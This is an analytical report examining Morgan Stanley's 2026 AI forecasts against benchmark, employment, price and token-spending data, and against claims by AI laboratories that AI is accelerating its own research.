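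Contamination means that a model has seen the answers during training. Anthropic checked for it by removing SWE-bench problems that Mythos Preview might have memorized, using increasingly strict filters. According to *Section 6*, the results stayed stable and Mythos Preview kept its lead throughout, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gains in programming. It is harder to test whether laboratories train their models heavily on the kinds of task that popular benchmarks contain, which would raise scores more than general ability.

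Reliability matters most for the bank's economic argument. By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks half the time, but to succeed 80% of the time it needed tasks of about one hour. Putting both figures into METR's curve gives $b \approx 0.53$. For 95% success, the same curve gives

$$t = 14 \times 19^{-1/0.53} \approx 0.05 \text{ hours},$$

or about three minutes. METR does not publish horizons at very high success rates, because measuring them would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result, so the three minutes is only a rough illustration. But a company that cannot check each result will care more about the 95% figure than about the 14 hours.

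METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. The chart tends to be shared without these caveats. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

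*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of that difference arises because Naam derived the benchmark figures from index scores instead of using METR's measurements, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. Task lengths at OpenAI also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

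METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

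## Surveys and official statistics on jobs and prices

A model can do well on GDPval's office tasks without changing anyone's job, because companies must first reorganize their work around it. The bank's claims about employment and prices therefore need evidence from companies and national statistics. Fortune's March heading, "Jobs Are Already Disappearing", was based on a survey of executives that Morgan Stanley had published in February, before any of the models the bank was forecasting were public.

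### The survey of executives

Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (February 5, 2026) reports a survey of 935 executives in five industries that the bank expected AI to affect most in the near term: sellers of everyday consumer goods, real estate, transportation, health-care equipment and services, and cars. The executives said that over the previous 12 months AI had led their companies to eliminate 11% of jobs and leave another 12% unfilled. New hires equal to 18% of jobs offset most of these losses, and the bank put the net loss at 4%.

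The published figures give a different answer:

$$11 + 12 - 18 = 5.$$

Rounding probably explains the difference. If the exact figures were 10.7, 11.7 and 18.3, for example, each would round to the published number and the net loss would be 4.1%.

The article lists the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. Two weeks later, in Morgan Stanley's podcast episode *AI at Work* (2026), Rachel Fletcher, the bank's head of European sustainability research, added the United Kingdom, making up the five countries that Fortune mentioned. The bank later repeated the survey in industries whose work is closer to what LLMs do, and Pound Sterling Live, a British currency-news site, reported the results.

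| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Consumer goods retail, real estate, transportation, health care, cars | Banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors, professional services |
| Jobs eliminated | 11% | 12% |
| Jobs left unfilled | 12% | 15% |
| New hires | 18% | 22% |
| Net change, all countries | −4% | −5% |
| Net change, United Kingdom | −8% | −6% |
| Net change, Germany | −4% | +1% |
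| Productivity gain | 11.5% | 9.6% |

American companies in the first survey reported a 2% net gain in jobs due to AI. Lichtenberg gave only the 4% average loss, so Fortune's mostly American readers could easily have concluded that AI was reducing employment in the United States.

The average is also a poor measure of ordinary companies, because the bank surveyed only companies that had used AI for at least a year, and most had used it for more than two. Byrd therefore called the results "likely" the "worst-case scenario" for the workforce. The average also depends on the mix of company sizes: companies with fewer than 49 employees reported a net gain of 4%, and those with 501 to 1,000 employees a net loss of 15%, so a sample with more small companies could have shown an overall gain instead of a loss.

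A more serious problem is that the survey relied on executives to judge what AI had caused and had no comparison group of similar companies without AI. Car companies reported the largest net loss, 10% worldwide and 13% in Europe, and Fletcher acknowledged that weak sales might be part of the reason. According to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount*, British companies lost 23% of their jobs, the same as the average for all countries (11% plus 12%), but new hires came to only 15%. Fletcher suggested that higher labor costs could have held down British hiring.

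The wording of the causal claim also varied. The bank's article said that AI adoption "had led to" the eliminated jobs. Two weeks later, Fletcher said only that AI "contributed to" them. In March, Lichtenberg made a stronger claim than either, describing the net reduction as "directly attributable to AI adoption".

Companies in a broader survey expected much less change. S&P Global asked businesses around the world how AI investment would affect their employment over the next year. The net balance was −2 points, meaning that the share of companies expecting a decrease was roughly 2 percentage points larger than the share expecting an increase.

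### Layoffs and national employment figures

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total. The number of cuts attributed to AI was 160% higher than in the same months of 2025.

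However, total cuts fell by 41% over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Much of the fall came from government, which had made very large cuts in 2025, but even without government the total fell by nearly a quarter. Cuts for reasons other than AI roughly halved, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. If AI had been adding many layoffs to the usual ones, the total should have risen. Some employers may have started to give AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing". The count records the reasons employers give, so it cannot separate these cuts from those AI caused.

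The monthly figures also depend heavily on a few companies. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October and 20,992 in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, accounted for 15,790 across all industries. Procter & Gamble had just announced plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. Much of the November increase therefore probably consists of cuts that Procter & Gamble plans to make over the next four years.

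Challenger's numbers are hard to reconcile with the executives' answers. Employers cited AI for 54,694 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025. American companies with half a million employees in total would have reached that number by eliminating 11% of their jobs, and Walmart alone has about three times that many employees in the United States. Many cuts never become public, and the 11% is an average for all five countries, but the gap is so large that executives probably attributed a good deal of ordinary restructuring to AI.

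National employment was weak at the end of 2026, but the details do not clearly show that AI was the cause. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The monthly estimate has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so the loss is too small to distinguish from no change, but the government also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs.

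*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Few of those are jobs that an LLM could do. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 that month, bringing its decline over the year to a million. One economist quoted in the article took this to mean that employers were running out of people to hire. The decline could also include displaced workers who had stopped looking for work, since the unemployment rate doesn't count them. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the weak hiring with high interest rates and inflation, which would slow hiring with or without AI.

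### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records offer better evidence because researchers can compare workers by age and occupation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of US firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks LLMs could affect.

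They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed group rose about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three, and

$$\frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} \approx 0.81,$$

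which puts young people's employment in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Firms got there mainly by hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so over-hiring by the technology industry during the pandemic is unlikely to explain all of it. It also persists when they account for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They still found a gap in the same direction when they compared workers at the same firm in the same month, where a fall in the firm's sales would affect both groups. Employment declines mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them and is flat or rising where they use it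 to help them work, which is hard to explain by interest rates.

The gap narrows when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and part of it emerged before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

Other researchers give interest rates a much larger role. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk began rising in occupations exposed to AI in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, at about the time the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. The period after ChatGPT appears to have a large effect on exposed occupations, but the effect is no longer significant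 when the statistical model includes interest rates. In a separate analysis of about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this decline also began before ChatGPT.

This is strong evidence against blaming AI for what happened in 2022 and 2023, but weaker evidence about 2026. Someone who leaves university and never gets a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the claims data miss the people whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues found to be losing out. The LinkedIn analysis also leaves out graduates who had not started a job within three years, and its job records end in December 2024. The payroll gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The two studies are fairly consistent if higher interest rates began the decline and AI has since prolonged it, though neither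 can prove this.

Most studies of whole economies find little effect from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States in which AI exposure or adoption had no discernible relationship with overall employment. It also cites narrower effects, including a 2% fall in writing jobs on one freelance platform within four months of ChatGPT's release and a 5.2% fall in writers' monthly earnings. Frank and colleagues mention a second round of Danish research in which nearly everyone at supportive workplaces used chatbots, with no measurable effect on earnings. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) notes that the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, blame most of the weakness in youth employment on a cooling economy and mismatched skills.

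*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that occupations exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to the wider economy. This complicates much of this research, because when AI and the economy change at the same time, a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations partly measures the business cycle.

Morgan Stanley's own economists were closer to the sceptics than to the March note. Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026), an article published on April 14, called the effect on employment modest. It found that unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 had risen most in exposed occupations, but the evidence was weaker when it used the bank's own measures of automation. In a May 1 podcast episode, also called Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026), Seth Carpenter, the bank's global chief economist, said the broad labor market showed "remarkably little disruption".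 He also said productivity in exposed industries had risen mainly because output grew faster, with little contribution from shorter hours.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations without yet noticeably reducing total employment. The payroll data end in June 2026, too early to show how the models released that spring affected hiring.

### From cheap tokens to cheaper services

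The bank's prediction that prices will fall follows from AI doing tasks for a small fraction of the wages it replaces. A company that saves money this way cuts its prices to win customers. Its competitors then adopt AI and match the cuts, and the price of the service falls towards the lower cost of providing it. According to Lichtenberg, the bank expected this in many industries where AI "ostensibly 'replicates'" human work "at a severely reduced cost".

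Byrd's April example of $55 in saved labor illustrates the first step. At an hour and a half per task, the example assumes labor costs of about $37 an hour. If the task takes 50,000 tokens at $5 per million, the computing costs 25 cents, less than half a percent of the labor cost. A task that used a million tokens would cost $5 in computing.

The example leaves out the time someone spends checking the result and the cost of redoing failed work. If $f$ is the share of attempts that a person must redo from scratch and $m$ is the checking time in hours, the average saving per task is

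$$55(1 - f) - 37m - 0.25$$

dollars. The failure rates and checking times in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the saving changes.

| Share of attempts redone | Checking time | Average saving per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $54.75 |
| 10% | 10 minutes | About $43 |
| 20% | 20 minutes | About $31 |
| 50% | 45 minutes | About zero |

The price of tokens hardly matters in any of these cases. Cutting it to zero would add 25 cents to the saving, while cutting the checking time from 20 minutes to ten would add about $6. Uncaught errors can cost even more. If one task in 200 contains a mistake that costs $5,000 to fix, errors add an average of $25 per task. Law firms are an example of the problem. The bank's economists noted in their April article that these firms use AI widely for drafting, review and research, but still need people to interpret, negotiate and give final approval.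 The firms have kept hiring junior lawyers in large numbers.

Integration costs are another omission. *Why the biggest AI opportunity is still ahead* (Zentner and Wolfe, 2026), an August article by two economists in Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business, lists what a company may have to pay for before AI is useful, including better data systems, cybersecurity, staff training and redesigned work. If a company spent $1 million on this and used the result for 50,000 tasks, each task would cost $20 more. Zentner and Wolfe also expect a delay, because companies often spend first and see the benefit in productivity or profits later.

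Even a large saving on individual tasks need not produce a large fall in price. Suppose labor makes up 60% of the price of a service, AI takes over a fifth of that labor, and it saves 57% of the cost of the work it takes over, as in the third row of the table. If competition passes on the whole saving, the price falls by

$$0.60 \times 0.20 \times 0.57 \approx 7\%.$$

With Byrd's saving of over 99%, the price would fall by 12%. Wage growth of 3% a year raises the same price by 1.8% a year, which would roughly offset a 7% fall spread over three or four years. Prices would fall rapidly only if AI took over most of the work in a service within a short time.

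Companies may also pass on only part of the saving to customers, even when they compete. In the February survey article, the bank told investors that fully adopting AI could save some industries the equivalent of more than half of their expected 2026 pre-tax earnings. Its US strategists raised their forecasts for profit margins at S&P 500 companies by 0.4 percentage points for 2026 and 0.6 for 2027. Byrd argued in Morgan Stanley's April episode that owners of scarce computing power would have "a lot of pricing power on the tokens". A dollar of saving that goes to the company adopting AI, or to the company selling it tokens, can't also go to customers, so higher profit forecasts leave less room for prices to fall.

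### Prices, productivity and pay

The January notes predicted early signs of rapid price declines in the second half of 2026, mainly in services. But Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that annual headline inflation, measured by the price index for personal consumption, rose from 3.6% in September to 3.8% in October.

But headline inflation is a poor test of a prediction about particular services. In April, Morgan Stanley's podcasters described a historic disruption of energy markets caused by the conflict in Iran, and tariffs that raised the price of steel. The AI boom itself increases demand for electricity, equipment and electricians. These effects could easily hide a fall in the price of a few services. If services that make up 2% of household spending became 20% cheaper in a year, inflation would be only 0.4 percentage points lower.

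The better test would be the consumer and producer price indexes for services such as tax preparation, bookkeeping, translation and legal work. Producer prices matter more because businesses buy most of the services that AI can perform, and households notice only when those businesses lower their own prices. Even these indexes would not capture some of the effect. A company that replaces a translator with a chatbot cuts its costs sharply, but the translator's price may not change.

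The headline figures show no general fall in prices and do not support the bank's prediction, but they could miss early declines in the prices of a few services.

The evidence on productivity is mixed. Lichtenberg reported in March that Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, saw signs of AI in newly revised national figures, and that Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, agreed that AI was raising productivity. Carpenter said more cautiously in Morgan Stanley's May episode that the data were beginning to show "perhaps a bit" of AI's positive effects. The bank's survey, in which American executives reported gains of 10.8% from AI, implies a much larger effect. If companies producing a fifth of the economy's output had achieved that, they would have added about 2.2 percentage points to national productivity growth, roughly as much as the country gains in an average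 year. Either such companies were a smaller part of the economy or the executives were too optimistic.

The argument that inflation would fall depended largely on faster productivity growth. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, told senators in April that AI investment was likely to raise productivity and so allow lower interest rates. But inflation was still rising in October.

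Workers' share of national income was probably falling. It depends on pay, prices and productivity:

$$\text{labor share} = \frac{\text{hourly pay}}{\text{price of output} \times \text{output per hour}}.$$

According to Rainey's figures, hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year to November while inflation was about 3.7%. Even with no growth in output per hour, that implies a fall of about 0.7% in labor's share, and any growth would have lowered it further. The calculation is rough because it uses consumer prices and leaves out benefits.

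A falling labor share and rising prices would be expected if AI replaced some labor and companies kept the savings as profit. A jump in energy prices could have the same effect, because wages usually take time to catch up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting to AI by changing how many people they employed, with little change in base pay, so AI is a less likely explanation for the weak wages.

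### How much companies use AI

The effects on prices and jobs were still small, probably mainly because adoption was limited. In Morgan Stanley's February 10 episode, Byrd expected only a few leading users to make full use of the new models, with the average user lagging behind. In April, Byrd's favorite example of a fast adopter was a friend with a software company whose programmers had just written their last code by hand.

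Zentner and Wolfe cite a Stanford report in which 88% of organizations had adopted AI. They also cite a study in which only about a fifth of S&P 500 companies had AI in production or deeply embedded in their work in 2025. By July 2026, about 25% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned at least one measurable effect of AI in their earnings calls or conference talks, up from 15% in the third quarter of 2025.

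As evidence that AI use was taking off, Byrd cited a rise in weekly token use of "a couple hundred percent in a couple months". The source appears in the transcript as "OpenRadar", which is probably OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Its customers are not typical of American businesses. Token use can also rise without an increase in the number of tasks. Byrd said that an agent uses about ten times as many tokens as a simple query, so token use would triple if 22% of tasks moved from queries to agents.

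The bank's first dedicated survey of AI use at US companies, published on December 2, suggests much slower growth at large firms. 中金在线's *摩根士丹利：美国企业AI需求加速 明年Token支出或翻倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial website, reports that the bank surveyed 103 AI decision-makers in September. They worked at companies that had annual revenue of at least $500 million and already used AI in their operations. The companies' token spending had grown 23% over the previous 12 months, and respondents expected it to grow 28% over the next 12. Use may have grown faster than spending if tokens became cheaper. The bank also noted that some companies had badly underestimated their spending in earlier conversations.

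The median company spent $175 a month on tokens for each employee who used AI. Assuming that 30% to 40% of employees did so, the bank estimated that the median company spent $5 million to $7 million a year. It multiplied this by the 6,409 US companies of that size to get a national total of $34 billion to $46 billion. That total could be too low, because it should be based on the average, which a few very heavy users would raise well above the median. It could also be too high, because the calculation assumes that all 6,409 companies used AI as much as the ones in the survey. The bank expected the total to grow by about 30% in its base case and to double in its bull case.

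These figures also provide a check on Byrd's $55 example. At $5 per million tokens, $175 a month buys 35 million tokens. If each task took 50,000 tokens and saved an hour and a half, every employee who used AI would complete 700 tasks a month and save 1,050 hours of work, equal to the monthly hours of six or seven full-time employees. The employment and productivity figures are incompatible with savings on that scale. Real tasks must use far more tokens than Byrd assumed, or most tokens must save much less labor, perhaps because companies use many of them on failed attempts, experiments and features of their own products.

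About 96% of the companies surveyed had measures to control AI costs, although only 36% set limits or quotas on use. Most preferred cheaper ways of getting the same result, such as sending simple requests to smaller models, and 83% used open-weight models for at least some work. These alternatives weaken the pricing power that Byrd expected token sellers to have.

Half of the companies named data analysis and reporting among their three largest uses of tokens, 47% named internal technical support and 40% named writing software. The bank observed that companies mostly used AI for frequent tasks whose results are easy to verify, as the arithmetic of the $55 task would suggest. It saw much more room for automation in customer service, forecasting, human resources and sales.

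## Laboratory executives and the forecast of self-improving AI

Morgan Stanley's analysts relied on accounts of where AI was heading from the leaders of the companies that build it. On February 27, Byrd told listeners of the bank's podcast to expect more statements from AI executives about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. If AI could do that, progress would no longer depend on how many researchers a laboratory could hire, and it might become much faster than any past trend.

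### What the executives said

At the bank's March conference, several executives of American LLM developers warned that progress would "surprise, and potentially shock, investors." Lichtenberg did not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether they were describing models they had already tested or models they hoped to build.

Altman told the same conference that one to five people might run an entire company, and that this was only a few years away. In India in February, he had predicted "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but Altman gave no dates. Very small companies could also become common without self-improving AI, if ordinary AI agents became cheap and reliable enough.

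Jimmy Ba made the most definite claim, writing in a message announcing his departure from xAI that self-improvement loops would likely go live "in the next 12 months". Byrd was probably referring to Ba when he mentioned an "ex-AI executive" on February 27, in which case the 12 months end in February 2027. They end by March 12, 2027 at the latest, since Lichtenberg had quoted the message by March 12, 2026. A day after that article, Lichtenberg gave the bank's version of the claim, that the loops could emerge "as early as the first half of 2027". This version is much harder to refute because it gives only the earliest likely date for the loops, while Ba gave a date by which they would probably exist.

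Ba also did not define "loop." The term could mean an AI system that designs and trains its successor on its own, or only that a company uses each model to help build the next.

### What insiders know and what they gain

Laboratory leaders see models months before the public does, and this can change their estimates of progress. When METR studied Anthropic's rate of progress in autumn 2026, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the historical rate to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. An executive who had seen those models had good reason to expect faster progress than an outsider did. But Ba had worked at xAI and had no such early access to models at Anthropic or OpenAI. By June xAI's entire founding team had left, and the company was renting well over half of its computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026).

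The same leaders gain when investors believe them. Anthropic published a long essay on self-improving AI on June 4, a week after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing and soon after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers suspected hype. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had earlier accused the company of using safety warnings to bring in rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic denies this. Ba no longer had an employer to promote, though a co-founder would normally still own shares.

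Evans doubts that anyone can predict how far the models will improve, but he rejects the view that the executives' forecasts are all marketing. He writes that many people "very deep in the science" believe them, and many others just as deep in the science do not. But sincere belief doesn't make a forecast accurate, and founders who have staked their careers on rapid progress are likely to be the people who most expected it in the first place.

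One comparison of public and private statements suggests that Anthropic was not exaggerating. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic could have rounded up to two if it had wanted only to impress investors.

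But Anthropic also had a reason to stay below two, because a doubling of progress due to AI is a threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. That statement deserves more weight than a remark on a conference stage because a company can be sued over false statements in a share prospectus, although lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk there.

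Agreement between executives adds little support to the forecast, because they had been repeating similar dates for a year. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described Anthropic as the only AI company with an official timeline of this kind, and expressed scepticism about that timeline. Investors who heard several leaders make similar predictions in March 2026 were probably hearing one widely shared opinion repeated.

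### Writing code, speeding up research and building a successor

To build a new model, a laboratory has to choose ideas, write code, run experiments on scarce chips, interpret the results and decide what goes into an expensive training run. AI can write nearly all of the code while people still do the rest. It can also speed up the whole process without being able to run it alone.

The arithmetic is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

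$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

Suppose writing code takes 30% of researchers' time. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.37 times as fast, and even instant coding would raise that only to 1.43. If AI instead made 90% of all the work ten times as fast, research would be more than five times as fast, but it would still need people for the other 10%, which AI would also have to do for recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

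The formula probably understates the benefit of easier coding, because it treats the mix of work people do as fixed. When code takes almost no effort to write, researchers also try things they would never have attempted otherwise. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person. With every model, he estimated that a researcher's total output would more than double, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Evans describes an analysis of GitHub data on software generally, in which developers' activity rose substantially but the number of finished products rose much less.

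### Anthropic's account of its own work

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

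The company also polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to two times as valuable. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

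Anthropic's tests of research ability are more informative because their tasks are fixed. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results show that Claude had become better than people at one kind of experiment, in which someone else sets the goal and success is measured by speed. They do not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast, because the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

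In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

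Anthropic also tried to measure judgment, which is probably the most important missing ability. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's answer better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. This sample favoured the models because the researcher had gone wrong every time. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' answers were rated better only about 20% of the time.

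Together the two results give a rough idea of how far the models had to go. If a share $w$ of a researcher's decisions are wrong turns, a model with these scores wins half the comparisons when

$$0.64w + 0.20(1-w) = 0.50, \qquad w \approx 0.68.$$

Mythos Preview would therefore match a researcher only if about two-thirds of that person's decisions were mistakes, and few people at a leading laboratory make mistakes that often.

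Anthropic similarly wrote that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that human code review had become a bottleneck. It expected AI to automate most of the development work while people continued to set the direction. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the essay's two authors, told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that progress was going to speed up "rather than stay the same, or diminish".

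### Evidence from METR and other laboratories

METR tested the speed-up from inside Anthropic, where a team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free tokens. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

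METR drew partly on Anthropic's capability index for its overall estimate that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

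METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration still under way in October, though it thought other factors had helped to start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Morgan Stanley had expected progress to speed up because laboratories were increasing their compute so fast, so the bank may have been right that progress would accelerate but wrong about why.

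On METR's evidence, AI was already speeding up research in October 2026, but it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life".

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger gain for each researcher, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the software. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, making two in total. To reach four units while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three. New software ideas need both researchers and chips for experiments, and if the two matter equally, progress in software grows with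 the square root of the labor. Tripling it therefore takes

$$3^2 = 9$$

times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of two, software would need to contribute 1.8 units, and the same steps would give a labor gain of only about three. The agreement with the staff's estimate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people often overrate how much AI helps them.

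Evidence from other laboratories is thinner. Naam compared data from OpenAI and Google with benchmark forecasts and found that the tasks AI could reliably complete were far shorter than the forecasts implied. This suggests that AI was still some way from running long research projects at either company. The comparison does not measure whether research there had sped up, and AI could speed it up considerably while handling only short tasks.

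In METR's wider tests in November, Kinniment and colleagues found the public models weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, the models failed to design useful evaluations, a task much closer than coding to deciding what research to do. One explanation, reported by Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, but is difficult to use when success takes months to confirm, as with a new research direction.

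### Forecasters outside the laboratories

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sells no models, moved its dates sharply forward in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

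Most of their methods extend a recent trend until it reaches the required level.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of the research speed-up from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
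| Projection of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Only the first method supports Ba's 12-month forecast, but it gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues include their estimate that the speed-up in May was small. The other methods give dates in the second half of 2027 or later.

These methods are also less independent than they look in a table, since several use data from Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the group. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without help from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Such a large surprise is a good reason to change one's mind, but also to doubt the model that had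 just failed. The group published quickly and invited corrections. It has no shares to sell, but it also has something to gain from being believed, because it wants governments and companies to slow AI development.

Other forecasters had expected slower progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Todd projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. This is close to Ba's forecast, but several months later.

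### What could stop the loop

Even an AI that could build its successor might not produce runaway progress. Suppose each new generation makes research $a$ times as fast, but the next improvement takes $b$ times as much work to find. If the first generation takes 12 months, the following ones take

$$12 \cdot \frac{b}{a}, \quad 12 \cdot \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^2, \quad \ldots$$

months. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.2$, the second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7, so progress keeps accelerating. With the numbers reversed, they take 15 months and almost 19, and the loop slows down even though AI does all the work. Nobody has measured either number well enough to know which case applies.

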